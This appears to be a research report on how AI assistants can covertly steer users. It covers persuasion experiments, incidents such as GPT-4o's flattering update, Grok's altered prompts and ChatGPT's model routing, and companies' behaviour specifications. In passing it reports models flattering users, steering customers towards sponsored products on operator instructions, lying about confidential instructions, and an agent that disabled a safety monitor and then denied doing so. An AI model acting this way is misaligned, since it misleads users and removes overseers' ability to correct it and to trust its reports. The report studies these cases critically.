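Once people have been steered, correcting specific claims seems to work better than a debriefing about bias. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, instructed AI models to argue for conspiracy theories with people who were unsure about them. The models increased belief in the theories, and participants who had talked to them reported more trust in AI than those whose model had argued against a theory. Later corrections reversed the increase in belief. People learn from a correction which arguments were false, but a debriefing about bias may explain only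 why they heard those arguments. If a company's assistant has steered its users, a list of the distorted recommendations might therefore help them more than an apology.

All these warnings came from researchers or their software, and nobody disputed them. Outside experiments, exposure often begins with a journalist or a former employee, and the company may deny it the same day. When human advisors disclose a conflict of interest in person, listeners can feel pressure to follow their advice, but a warning about the chatbot in the interface probably doesn't create that pressure. A chatbot that announced its own sponsor might have a different effect. It could seem frank, or it could use the announcement to sell, as some of the models did with the sponsored books.

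### Finding out from bad results

A user who gets no warning may still become suspicious after enough bad advice. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how much people learn from an assistant's record. The study was about error, since participants weren't told of any hidden aim, but a steered user often has only the assistant's record to judge by.

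Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant and could change their answers. In the first four conversations, the assistant always argued for the correct answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others.

When participants learned the correct answer after every conversation, the consistently wrong assistant persuaded them 21% of the time, compared with 67% for the consistently right one. They learned a lot from a short record, but some still followed an assistant they had seen fail repeatedly. Without feedback, the wrong assistant persuaded people 48% of the time and the right one 38%, a difference that Jones and colleagues don't consider reliable.

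In these experiments, reliance tended to be high from the start and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. Trust didn't build up slowly through good service. Hidden steering often produces no evidence of a mistake. For example, a reader who enjoys a sponsored novel never finds out that the assistant could have recommended a better one. For users like this, learning about the steering may be the first feedback they get.

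### What a short paid study can't show about a long relationship

The book experiment took about 11 minutes, and the study with live warnings took 30. Participants had never used the chatbot before and had no plans to use it again. Someone who has used an assistant for two years may rely on its memory of their projects and on the skill they have built in asking it questions. The experiments therefore leave out most of the difficulty of switching, which was one of the main reasons people stayed with Facebook.

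The existing AI experiments also leave out most of what a betrayal could damage, such as trust built through personal conversations or years of use. A person who has discussed a divorce with an assistant, and then learns that it was trying to keep them online, may react far more strongly than someone who was steered to the wrong e-book. But two years of good answers could also lead that person to excuse the incident. We can't tell from these experiments which effect would be stronger.

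The participants in the book experiment had also agreed beforehand to take part in studies that involve deception, so the debriefing may have shocked them less than it would shock ordinary customers. They learned that researchers had arranged the steering for a study that was now over, whereas a customer would have to blame a company that still had their payment details and might steer them again.

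People's immediate reactions can overstate or understate the lasting effect. Facebook users' anger about their filtered feeds soon faded, whereas the damage to trust from a lie in Schweitzer's trust game appeared only after several rounds. Smith and colleagues measured a fall in general trust right after the debriefing. That fall could fade within a week, or it could make people slower to forgive the next assistant that disappoints them.

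Repeated warnings may also become less effective. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect that people could get used to intent disclosures, as many already have to cookie notices. Someone who reads "this assistant will try to persuade you" every morning for a year may stop paying attention to it, or decide that the assistant has caused no harm so far.

A company could answer many of these questions by secretly steering some of its long-standing users, telling half of them later and recording who left, but this would be much like what angered Facebook's users in 2014. Researchers could avoid the deception by recruiting volunteers who agree to use an assistant for several months, knowing that it may have a hidden aim. But those volunteers would be on their guard from the first day, which ordinary users usually aren't.

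## How have users reacted to undisclosed shaping of real AI assistants?

Between April 2025 and January 2026, ChatGPT and Grok users several times learned or suspected that something undisclosed was shaping the answers they received. They complained loudly, and the companies usually changed something within days. No published figures show a mass departure after any of these episodes, though few are precise enough to reveal a smaller one. The clearest wave of departures came in early 2026, over a military contract unrelated to ChatGPT's answers.

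### ChatGPT's flattering update

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company had expected the change to be subtle and hadn't announced it. By Sunday, OpenAI could tell from user feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce this behaviour and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

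The update added a training reward for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI thinks this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. It also said that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers.

A few expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no test before release measured flattery. A small group of ordinary users tried the new version without knowing about the flattery and seemed to like it. OpenAI released it largely because of their reaction.

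This looks mostly like a training error. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged flattery, and nothing suggests that anyone wanted the model to encourage rash decisions. But the company chose to train on approval, and its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, conceded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Outsiders have only the company's account of what it knew.

The flattering version was in full use for about three days, too short for much of an effect to appear in weekly or monthly user counts. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users when OpenAI withdrew the update. By August it had 700 million, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. This growth rules out a mass departure, but a few million people could have left unnoticed.

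Many users had valued the model's warmth long before the April 2025 update. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,154 posts from ChatGPT's main Reddit forum and found that posts about emotional attachment to ChatGPT and using it for mental health support began to increase soon after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users protested so strongly that the company promised within days to bring it back. In one widely supported post, a user credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression.

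The April exposure clearly hadn't put these people off. They may have thought OpenAI had fixed the problem, since they wanted back a different version from the one it had withdrawn. But some of what they missed was probably a milder form of the same agreeableness.

### The Reddit experiment

The day after OpenAI finished releasing its update, the moderators of the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView announced that University of Zurich researchers had secretly been running AI accounts there. People use the forum to invite others to argue against their opinions. Over about four months, the accounts had posted more than 1,700 comments, some in the voice of invented people such as a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. Some comments also used personal details about a member that an AI model had guessed from their earlier posts.

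Researchers deliberately tried to steer members of a Reddit forum with AI-written comments, to see how often AI could change people's minds. The forum's rules required people to disclose such comments. Members were angry, the moderators complained to the university, and Reddit threatened legal action. The researchers defended the study as important and low in risk, but decided not to publish it.

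The members had come to the forum for other people's views and hadn't chosen an AI advisor. The exposure gave them reason to doubt any stranger who argued well. A ChatGPT user who feels deceived can try Gemini, but a forum member can't tell which accounts to avoid, so the distrust spreads to honest members. There seem to be no published figures on whether people posted less there afterwards. The objections resembled those to Facebook's emotion experiment, but here the accounts had also lied about who they were.

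### Grok's altered instructions

In mid-May 2025, Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up a supposed genocide of white South Africans in replies to unrelated posts on the social network X. According to a company statement quoted by IT-Online, someone changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation on 14 May, telling it to give a particular response on a political topic.

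xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review and set up a team to monitor its answers around the clock. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources. The company didn't reveal who had made the May change, as *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* points out. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* observes that Musk himself often shares claims of violence and discrimination against white South Africans. That is a reason for suspicion, but it isn't evidence that he ordered the change.

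This is the clearest case of deliberate steering among the assistants, because somebody wrote an instruction to promote a political claim. Users caught it because it also affected answers to unrelated questions. If it had affected only answers to questions about South Africa, most people would have noticed nothing odd. The known incidents may therefore not be representative of all steering.

Publishing system prompts was unusual at the time. *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts* names only one other major AI company found to be doing it, Anthropic.

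There are no usage figures for just the days around 14 May. Aigazine's *Grok traffic surges to 385.7M visits as direct usage expands* cites estimates from the web-traffic firm Similarweb that show visits peaking in March 2025, running lower over the summer and growing again from October. The fall from the March peak may have begun before anyone altered the prompt, so it is weak evidence of how users reacted.

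### Grok's searches for Musk's opinions

Two months later, users found that Grok 4, a new model, sometimes searched for Musk's views before giving an opinion. In *Grok*, Willison (2025), an independent AI researcher, describes reproducing the behaviour on his first attempt. He asked Grok which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and requested a one-word answer. Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and answered "Israel". In another user's test, it searched for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine".

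No leak was needed to discover the searches, because they appeared in a summary of Grok's reasoning that any user could open. But someone who read only the answer would have taken it for Grok's own judgement.

Willison asked Grok for its system prompt and found no instruction to follow Musk, which would have been the obvious explanation. The prompt told Grok to look for sources representing all sides. When he asked whom "one" should support, instead of whom Grok supported, it searched more widely and wrote a long comparison. He guessed that Grok looked to Musk when asked for its opinion because it had inferred that xAI built it and Musk owned xAI.

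xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July. It also changed the prompt, as The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports, telling Grok to rely on its own analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. After the events of February and May, users had good reason to doubt another innocent explanation. But the inconsistent behaviour fits an unintended effect of training better than a plan, which would presumably have produced Musk's view every time.

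Use of Grok grew that summer. Daily downloads of its iPhone app rose from 52,000 before Grok 4's launch to 197,000 by 11 July, according to BusinessGhana's *Grok's AI companions drove downloads*. News of the searches was only starting to spread then, so the later figures are more useful. Ariel (2025), in *Grok's Mobile Revenue More Than Doubled This Summer*, estimates that the app's revenue rose from $2.6 million in June to $6.8 million in August, while ChatGPT's fell by 8%.

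MediaPost's *Latest Grok Model Drives Major Subscription Growth For xAI, Despite Concerns* concludes that Grok's controversial answers, which also included antisemitic posts, didn't hurt revenue. The figures can't establish that, because revenue might have tripled without the controversies. xAI had released a better model, a video generator and animated companions within weeks, and Musk was promoting them constantly.

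Many Grok users may also have learned little from the discovery that it consulted Musk's views. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, studied Reddit posts about AI assistants and found that politics and the identity of Grok's maker already shaped discussion of the previous model, Grok 3. Users who chose Grok because it was Musk's would be unlikely to leave over the discovery.

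### ChatGPT's switches to another model

When GPT-5 replaced the older models in August 2025, some users suspected that ChatGPT's new automatic system was sending their questions to cheaper, weaker models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that ChatGPT would start showing which model was answering.

In September, subscribers noticed that ChatGPT sometimes switched models partway through a conversation, replacing the one they had selected. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed this on 27 September in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. OpenAI was testing a system that passed messages on sensitive or emotional topics to a model better suited to them. The switch was temporary, and ChatGPT would name the active model if a user asked.

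OpenAI had announced the plan and its purpose on 2 September, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), but it didn't tell users at the moment the switch happened. Like the patients who used Baidu, few of whom had read its annual report, few people who open ChatGPT to talk about a bad week have read OpenAI's blog.

Paying ChatGPT customers were angry about the secret model switching, even though it was a safety measure and the more cautious answers may well have been better for someone in distress. Tech Edition's *OpenAI faces backlash over secret ChatGPT model switching* (2025) reports complaints that nobody could turn the system off and that the menu for choosing a model had become "UI theatre". Users had made similar objections in August. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of 1,482 posts protesting against GPT-4o's removal,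 quotes a user who compared OpenAI to a "tyrant parent" taking away a plate of food.

ChatGPT's subscribers had paid for a choice of model, and OpenAI was overriding it. Their reaction sounds like reactance, the resistance people feel when they lose a freedom. Reactance barely appeared when Rauchfleisch and Jungherr told participants about a political chatbot's aim, but those participants hadn't lost any choices. A good motive may do little to calm people who object to losing control.

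The protest over GPT-4o continued into 2026, when OpenAI retired the model for good. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covers 61,846 #keep4o posts on X from August 2025 to March 2026. The most common theme, in 15.3% of the posts clear enough to classify, was OpenAI's response and whether users could trust it. Another 7.9% were mainly about changes such as routing, and only 2.3% were about alternatives. People who used the hashtag wanted to keep GPT-4o, so they were unlikely to recommend other models. An AI model classified the posts, and Wu has so far checked its reliability only for the reasons people gave.

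Posting peaked around the model's retirement in February 2026, which OpenAI had announced about two weeks earlier. The announced retirement seems to have upset these users more than having the model secretly replaced for a few messages.

The movement's posts came from just 6,270 accounts, or about one for every 110,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users in August. No figures isolate the effect of routing on use. ChatGPT's monthly users grew by only 5% between August and November, while Gemini's grew by 30%, according to estimates cited in 9to5Mac's *ChatGPT returns to the top of the App Store after DoD deal* (2026). But Gemini had just gained a very popular image generator, and much of the trouble over GPT-5 fell in the same period.

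Over a longer period, posts about OpenAI became more negative while ChatGPT gained hundreds of millions of users. Rahimzadeh and colleagues found that the negative share rose from 27% in late 2022 to 46% in late 2025. For Anthropic, it fell from 49% to 27% between late 2023 and late 2025. Most users never post about an assistant, so the growing anger on Reddit may come from a small group of heavy users who notice every change.

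### Suggestions that looked like advertisements

Late in 2025, small cards recommending apps appeared in some ChatGPT conversations. Many people took them for advertisements, and the complaint spread through screenshots to users who had never seen a card. Paying subscribers were especially annoyed. OpenAI said the cards weren't advertisements but admitted it had handled them badly, switched them off and promised better controls. The main account of users' reactions is Automate Life's *OpenAI adjusts ChatGPT after ad-like app suggestions and promises tighter controls*, a slideshow made with AI assistance that contains no usage data.

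No evidence has emerged that anyone paid for a card, so paid steering remains a suspicion. OpenAI could still gain from the suggestions even without payment, because someone who books hotels inside ChatGPT has less reason to go elsewhere. A user who assumed that a card appeared only because it was relevant would have missed OpenAI's interest in showing it.

On 16 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test advertising in the free version of ChatGPT. *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (Schneier on Security, 2026), an essay that warns about AI advertising, reports that many users already believed they were seeing paid placements in ChatGPT's answers. The essay offers no evidence that they were right.

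Even advertising that a company announces can make people suspect hidden steering. Friestad and Wright's model predicts that if ChatGPT recommends a hotel chain, a user who knows that OpenAI sells advertising may wonder whether the chain paid, even if the recommendation is sound.

It is unclear whether ChatGPT lost users because of the announcement. Its share of daily US users of AI apps fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% in January 2026, according to figures from the analytics firm Apptopia cited by 9to5Mac. Nearly all of that fall came before the announcement, and *ChatGPT's market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap* (Nolan, 2026) links it to stronger competition. In a growing market, ChatGPT's number of users can also rise while its share falls. OpenAI counted 900 million weekly users by late February.

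Anthropic tried to profit from the issue with a Super Bowl campaign about advertising in ChatGPT. Its assistant, Claude, entered the top ten of the US App Store for the first time on 13 February. However, OpenAI retired GPT-4o the same day, and a Super Bowl campaign would probably have attracted downloads whatever it criticised.

### The Pentagon agreement

Two weeks later, the US Department of Defense ended a contract with Anthropic, which had refused to let it use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). OpenAI said it had secured similar limits. The agreement gave users a different reason to leave ChatGPT. Those who objected were protesting company policy, since nobody had accused ChatGPT of steering them.

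Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, gives estimates from the analytics firm Sensor Tower. On Saturday 28 February, Americans deleted the ChatGPT app almost four times as often as the day before. Over the next few days, deletions were about three times the previous month's average. One-star reviews rose by 775% on the Saturday, and Claude became the most downloaded app in the US App Store.

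Daily use changed much less. ChatGPT had 13% fewer US users on that Saturday than on the Friday, but only 2% fewer than the previous week, so most of the drop was probably the usual weekend lull. Lee doesn't give the number of deletions, but if deletions are normally rare, even a fourfold increase could leave the number of users almost unchanged, as with TikTok.

Claude could have succeeded without many people leaving ChatGPT. Its daily US users grew by roughly 27% in three days, but ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times larger than Claude's. If that ratio held in the United States and every new Claude user had come from ChatGPT, they would have been less than 0.5% of ChatGPT's US audience. ChatGPT was back at the top of the App Store in March, and 9to5Mac called the backlash short-lived.

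No comparable deletion figures exist for the steering episodes, so we can't conclude that people care more about military contracts than about steering. The Pentagon dispute also made leaving unusually easy. People knew exactly which company to blame, and they learned from the same news story that a rival had refused. Claude had also recently introduced a way to import memories from another assistant, which made switching easier. A user who disliked Grok's searches or ChatGPT's app cards had no such obvious alternative, and could also expect the problem to be fixed quickly.

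### How people choose and combine assistants

Most users have already tried more than one assistant. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 US users in June 2026 and weighted their answers to resemble American AI users. Zou works for Profound, which sells marketers data about how AI assistants mention their brands.

| Assistant | Used in the past month | Main assistant | Ranked in top three for trust by people who knew of it but didn't use it |
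|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 86% | 58% | 54% |
| Gemini | 77% | 25% | 60% |
| Claude | 34% | 7% | 41% |

The past-month figures for all eight assistants in the survey add up to about 2.9 assistants per person. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a smaller survey, found an average of 2.83 among 170 active users. Of the 14 people in that survey who had switched to Claude as their main assistant, 11 had come from ChatGPT, roughly as expected given ChatGPT's size.

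Only about 43% of Zou's respondents went beyond trying several assistants and used different ones as their main assistants for different tasks. These people can react to an exposure without deleting anything. For example, someone who suspects ChatGPT of favouring advertisers could take shopping questions to Gemini and keep using ChatGPT for work. OpenAI would still count that person as a weekly user, so the existing figures may not capture the most sensible response to the suggestion cards.

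Claude was the most trusted assistant in the survey, but eight times as many people used ChatGPT as their main assistant. Among people who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT, 59% placed Claude higher for trust, and among those who ranked both Claude and Gemini, 66% did. The gap between trust and use is partly explained by many users not knowing Claude well. Among Claude's own users, 76% ranked it in their top three, close to the 78% of ChatGPT users who did the same for ChatGPT. Zou thinks people come to trust Claude by using it, but the survey can't rule out that they tried it because they already trusted it.

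Zou also asked people to choose between imaginary subscriptions with different prices and features. Their choices implied that they valued avoiding sponsored answers at $6.46 a month, more than twice the $2.97 for keeping their conversations out of training. The highest implied value was $11.20, for keeping human reviewers from reading those conversations. The payments were hypothetical, though, and in Salvi and colleagues' bookshop most people who had kept a book didn't give it up after learning about the sponsorship.

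People would pay more to keep reviewers out of sensitive conversations than out of ordinary ones, but they would pay about the same to avoid sponsored answers in either. This is surprising because a sponsored answer about cancer treatment can do far more harm than one about headphones, as in Wei Zexi's case. Respondents may have seen advertisements as an annoyance rather than a source of bad advice.

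Many also knew little about how their assistant worked. More than 80% were concerned about how companies used their conversations, but roughly 60% didn't know whether their own assistant trained on them. Those who did know had taken more steps to protect their data, and knowing predicted these steps better than concern did. A company can state in one sentence whether its assistant trains on conversations, but it is much harder for a user to find out what the training has taught the assistant to recommend.

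## What do published behaviour specifications promise about steering, and can the promise be checked?

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules against steering users towards hidden aims. OpenAI's rules are strict about its own revenue and much looser about businesses that build products on its models. Users can check very little of this themselves. Researchers can test a model's answers, but they usually can't see the instructions and software that a company adds around the model. The few evaluators with inside access face limits on what they may publish.

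### What OpenAI promises

In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, under the heading "Don't have an agenda", OpenAI (2025) forbids the assistant to steer users "in pursuit of an agenda of its own", directly or indirectly. Its examples of steering include psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts, emphasising some viewpoints and omitting others, and refusing to discuss controversial topics.

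This is close to the idea of hidden steering, except for the words "of its own". If a travel site tells the model to favour one airline, the agenda belongs to the site rather than the model.

Another rule forbids the model from seeking revenue or upselling users on behalf of OpenAI or any other language model provider. In OpenAI's example, a user on the free plan is short of money, mostly wants coding hints and help with emails, and is curious about upgrading. The model should compare the plans and explain that the free one may be enough, and it would break the rule if it told this user to upgrade.

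The rule on flattery requires the facts in an answer to stay the same whatever opinion the user expresses. Praising a haiku without mentioning that it ignores the traditional syllable pattern violates it. OpenAI also rules out white lies, such as assuring someone who cheated on their partner that the partner will forgive them.

OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values on 29 October 2026 and announced the new version in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The foundational value is faithfulness to what people intend, and the other four concern avoiding harm, honesty, people's ability to decide for themselves, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), users and developers can still ask the model to take a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't infer that preference from what they seem to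 want to hear.

Much of the older text still seems a fair guide. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with its predecessor and found the firmest public commitments unchanged and the ranking of instructions fundamentally unchanged. He also quotes a new passage warning that a model serves people badly if it "optimizes for immediate approval" and takes the decision away from them if it privately decides what they really want. GPT can therefore point out that a user may regret sending an angry email, but shouldn't act as if the user had already decided against it.

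The new version also covers memory, which could make steering more precise. For example, an assistant that remembers a user's money worries could use them to sell insurance. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that GPT should answer questions about its use of context fully and accurately, and that users should never have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalisation.

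### What a developer may change

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by authority. Root rules come first, and nobody can override them in a conversation. System-level instructions from OpenAI rank next, followed by those from developers (the businesses that build products on OpenAI's models) and then those from users. The Spec's default rules also have a rank, which determines who can switch them off.

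| Rule in the October 2025 Model Spec | Rank | Can a developer explicitly override it? |
|---|---|---|
| Don't pursue revenue for OpenAI | Root | No |
| Present information objectively | User | Yes |
| Don't lie or mislead by omission | User | Yes, within OpenAI's usage policies |
| Don't flatter | User | Yes |

In the February 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) gave its own system messages the same authority as the Spec's firmest rules. By October it had placed those rules in a new, higher root rank, so a system message could no longer override them. As written, this prevents OpenAI from secretly instructing ChatGPT to push subscriptions.

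Developers have far more freedom. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. When a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action, the model should answer "No" and argue against it as if this were its own view. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. In another example, a developer doesn't want customers to know that its chatbot, Fred, runs on GPT-4. When a user asks directly, the approved answer is that Fred isn't sure.

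OpenAI argues in its defence that developers who impose overly restrictive rules on users "will be less competitive in an open market". Competition may discourage restrictions that users notice, such as a recipe app's refusal to discuss sport, but it does little to prevent hidden steering, because customers can't leave a product over a bias they don't know about.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives another reason for allowing these changes only through explicit instructions: they keep a shift in factual stance "transparent and legible". That is true when the user gives the instruction, but when a developer gives it in a system prompt, the developer can see the shift and the person reading the answer can't.

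OpenAI says it will not allow anyone to use its models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation, and its usage policies prohibit some forms of intentional deception. But it's hard to tell where permitted promotion ends. In Salvi and colleagues' bookshop, the chatbot described unsponsored books flatly and sponsored ones at length. This fits OpenAI's description of steering by selective emphasis, but a developer might reasonably see it as ordinary salesmanship.

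OpenAI holds its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT, to a higher standard. It promises to be transparent with users about the important rules behind the model's behaviour and about significant changes to that behaviour, such as those made through system messages. It also promises never to use system messages in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity. It encourages other businesses to follow similar principles but doesn't require them to. The same model can therefore be neutral about hotels in ChatGPT but favour certain hotels on a booking site, whose customers may not know which company's model is answering.

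Users can't necessarily check by asking the assistant. The October 2025 version ranks the possible responses to questions about confidential instructions and puts revealing them last, below lying. In OpenAI's example, a confidential instruction tells the model never to use the word "delve". When a user asks whether it has seen the words "Never use the word" recently and demands a yes or no, the approved answer is "NO".

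OpenAI expected such questions to come mostly from people trying to trick the model into revealing secrets, but a shopper who suspects a paid recommendation also has a good reason to ask something similar. OpenAI allows the model to lie only to protect instructions explicitly marked as confidential, so if the developer has marked its instructions that way, the assistant's denial is weak evidence that the recommendation is neutral.

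### Anthropic, xAI and other companies

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution is stricter about honesty. It says Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it talks to, including with white lies or technically true statements chosen to create a false impression. A business that uses Claude can give it a different name and tell it not to reveal which model it is, but Claude shouldn't deny being Claude. Under these rules, Fred could decline to answer but couldn't pretend not to know.

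The constitution also forbids influencing people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reasoning. Claude may appeal to emotion or self-interest only where the appeal is accurate and relevant. Anthropic adds a test. If Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. The same test, applied to a company, would catch most of the conduct that angered users of Facebook and Honey.

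Operators, Anthropic's term for the businesses that deploy Claude, can restrict what it does for users but can't turn it against users' basic interests. They can limit it to their own products, but they can't have it invent a deadline to hurry a customer into buying. Anthropic also doesn't want Claude to flatter people or to encourage use that they wouldn't endorse on reflection.

Its main reason is that people will need to trust what AI systems tell them as those systems become more capable and influential. A model that often slightly distorts the truth affects everyone who uses it, which is many more people than a single salesperson doing the same would affect.

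Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. Rules are easier to check, because an evaluator can give a model the case of the hard-up user on the free plan a thousand times and count how often it recommends upgrading. Good character is harder to measure, although it may be a better guide in cases the rules don't cover.

xAI, which began publishing Grok's system prompts in May 2025, discloses something different. Because the model actually receives these prompts, they can reveal steering that a statement of ideals would leave out. But they don't reveal what the model learned in training. When Grok 4 searched for Elon Musk's opinions, Willison found nothing in its prompt that told it to. A reader who had checked every line would still have been surprised.

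Microsoft published its own AI rulebook in September 2026, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026). Google's published policy guidelines for its Gemini app deal mostly with harmful content. Some of Meta's internal chatbot rules became public in August 2025 only because Reuters obtained them.

### A stated aim can differ from the model's behaviour

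OpenAI says the Model Spec partly describes how its models behave and partly sets a target, and usually writes it for a date up to three months ahead. The February and October 2025 versions both state that the models in use don't yet fully reflect it, and Constantin reports that the October 2026 version says the same. One biased answer therefore doesn't show that OpenAI has broken its promise.

A public target is still useful. OpenAI says it helps people tell whether a behaviour is "a bug or a feature". When ChatGPT began flattering its users in April 2025, for example, anyone could see that this went against the company's stated intentions. But if an assistant is caught favouring a sponsor, the company can also cite its published rule against this and excuse the favouritism as a training error, which outsiders will struggle to disprove.

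OpenAI gives four reasons why its models depart from the Spec. Training may lag behind a new version. It may accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, as rewarding approval seems to have done in the flattery case, and it can't cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in unfamiliar situations.

This last problem is especially serious for promises about steering. A model might learn to be neutral about political parties but still favour one brand of mattress. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside its models, wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A company can therefore sincerely train a model to be honest and still release one that misleads people in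 situations the company didn't test.

Models can also fail seriously when their developer has written clear rules. Constantin reports that OpenAI disclosed such a case in October 2026, in which an agent took out a safety monitor and afterwards denied it. The Spec had prohibited false statements about the model's own actions by default for at least a year, though this incident was not an attempt to steer a customer.

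### Tests of adherence

OpenAI has tested its own models against the Spec since at least February 2025. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* described early results that showed progress over time and room for improvement. In March 2026, OpenAI released Model Spec Evals, a public set of test scenarios that tries to cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible with a few examples of each.

OpenAI reports that newer models comply more often and believes this reflects broad, genuine improvement, though it attributes a small part of the gain to judging older models by rules written after their training. Because the scenarios are public, others can examine them and run the tests.

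Testing a few examples per rule can reveal a widespread problem but not a rare one. Suppose that one answer in 1,000 steers the user improperly. A test with 20 relevant questions would miss this about 98% of the time. If 900 million people each asked ten questions a week, they would receive 9 million such answers.

An average score can also hide the failures that matter most. A model that breaks ten formatting rules could score the same as one that breaks ten honesty rules, so a user worried about steering needs the results for the relevant sections.

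### An operator's instructions can change the advice

The models' obedience to operators is often the more immediate problem for users. In a test of 23 models, most recommended a more expensive sponsored flight when the operator's instructions nudged them towards it. The five models in Salvi and colleagues' bookshop study also followed instructions to persuade customers and, in one version, to hide the persuasion.

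These results appear to contradict the published promises, though this is less clear for OpenAI's models. The root rule against pursuing revenue covers companies that provide language models, not travel sites, and developers can override the default rules on objectivity and lying. A model that recommends the more expensive flight on a developer's explicit instruction may therefore be following the Spec, at least if it stops short of manipulation. If so, a better-trained model might steer customers more reliably.

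The constitution's stricter limits on operators should make Claude harder to use in this way. But Claude Opus 4.5 was one of the five models in the bookshop study, and they didn't differ significantly in persuasiveness. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 before it published the constitution, so the study doesn't test the current text. The study is also a weak test because promoting a sponsored book that suits the reader just as well does little harm. A fairer test would require the model to recommend something clearly worse for the customer.

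### The product includes more than the model

OpenAI says that the Spec describes the model and "not the entire product". ChatGPT also includes memory, custom instructions, monitoring and other software. In September 2025, a routing system in ChatGPT moved subscribers' emotional conversations to a different model. Both models could have followed every rule in the Spec even if users did not know about the switch.

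Advertising raises the same difficulty. The Spec can forbid a model to pursue revenue, but separate software may place a hotel advertisement beside the model's answer. When OpenAI announced its advertising test in January 2026, it promised that advertisements would not influence ChatGPT's answers. That promise addresses the greater danger, because in the bookshop study a chatbot's persuasion influenced choices far more than a sponsored book's position on the page did.

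Keeping advertisements out of the answers doesn't remove every commercial motive. A company that sells advertising earns more when people stay longer, and could train a model to keep them talking without mentioning a product. In March 2026 OpenAI described a commitment to optimise answers for users' benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The corresponding section of the October 2025 version mentioned revenue but not time spent on the site, so OpenAI seems to have extended the commitment. It still has to decide which time is beneficial. Someone who talks to ChatGPT for three hours on a lonely evening may say that it helped, but those hours would also benefit OpenAI's advertising business.

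The Spec now partly covers memory, since OpenAI has given GPT instructions for using memories. But if other software selects which memories to supply, the model may explain its answer honestly without having any information about why it received those memories and not others.

### Who can check?

Users can readily notice steering that is clumsy or out of place, as they did when Grok brought up South Africa in unrelated conversations, but they are unlikely to notice a slight preference. Suppose five hotels are equally good and an honest assistant recommends each of them 20% of the time, while a steered assistant recommends its sponsor 30% of the time. A traveller normally has one conversation with the assistant, but would need about 140 separate ones to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference statistically.

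Users can at least check whether a company has changed its promises. OpenAI has placed the Spec in the public domain and publishes a log of changes. Mowshowitz compared two versions and found that OpenAI had lowered the rank of its rule on controlling side effects, so that users could override it when previously nobody could. He regretted the change, though it may make little practical difference. If OpenAI weakened its rule on revenue in the same way, somebody would probably notice within days.

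Researchers can run the 140 hotel conversations in minutes by connecting to a model directly. They can also change one detail at a time, such as whether a hotel pays commission, and measure its effect. But a direct connection leaves out ChatGPT's memory, its advertising and some of its instructions. OpenAI can also add its own system messages, and the October 2025 Spec acknowledges that developers may not know they exist. A test that finds no steering shows that the model was neutral under the test's conditions, but the version in the consumer app could still behave differently.

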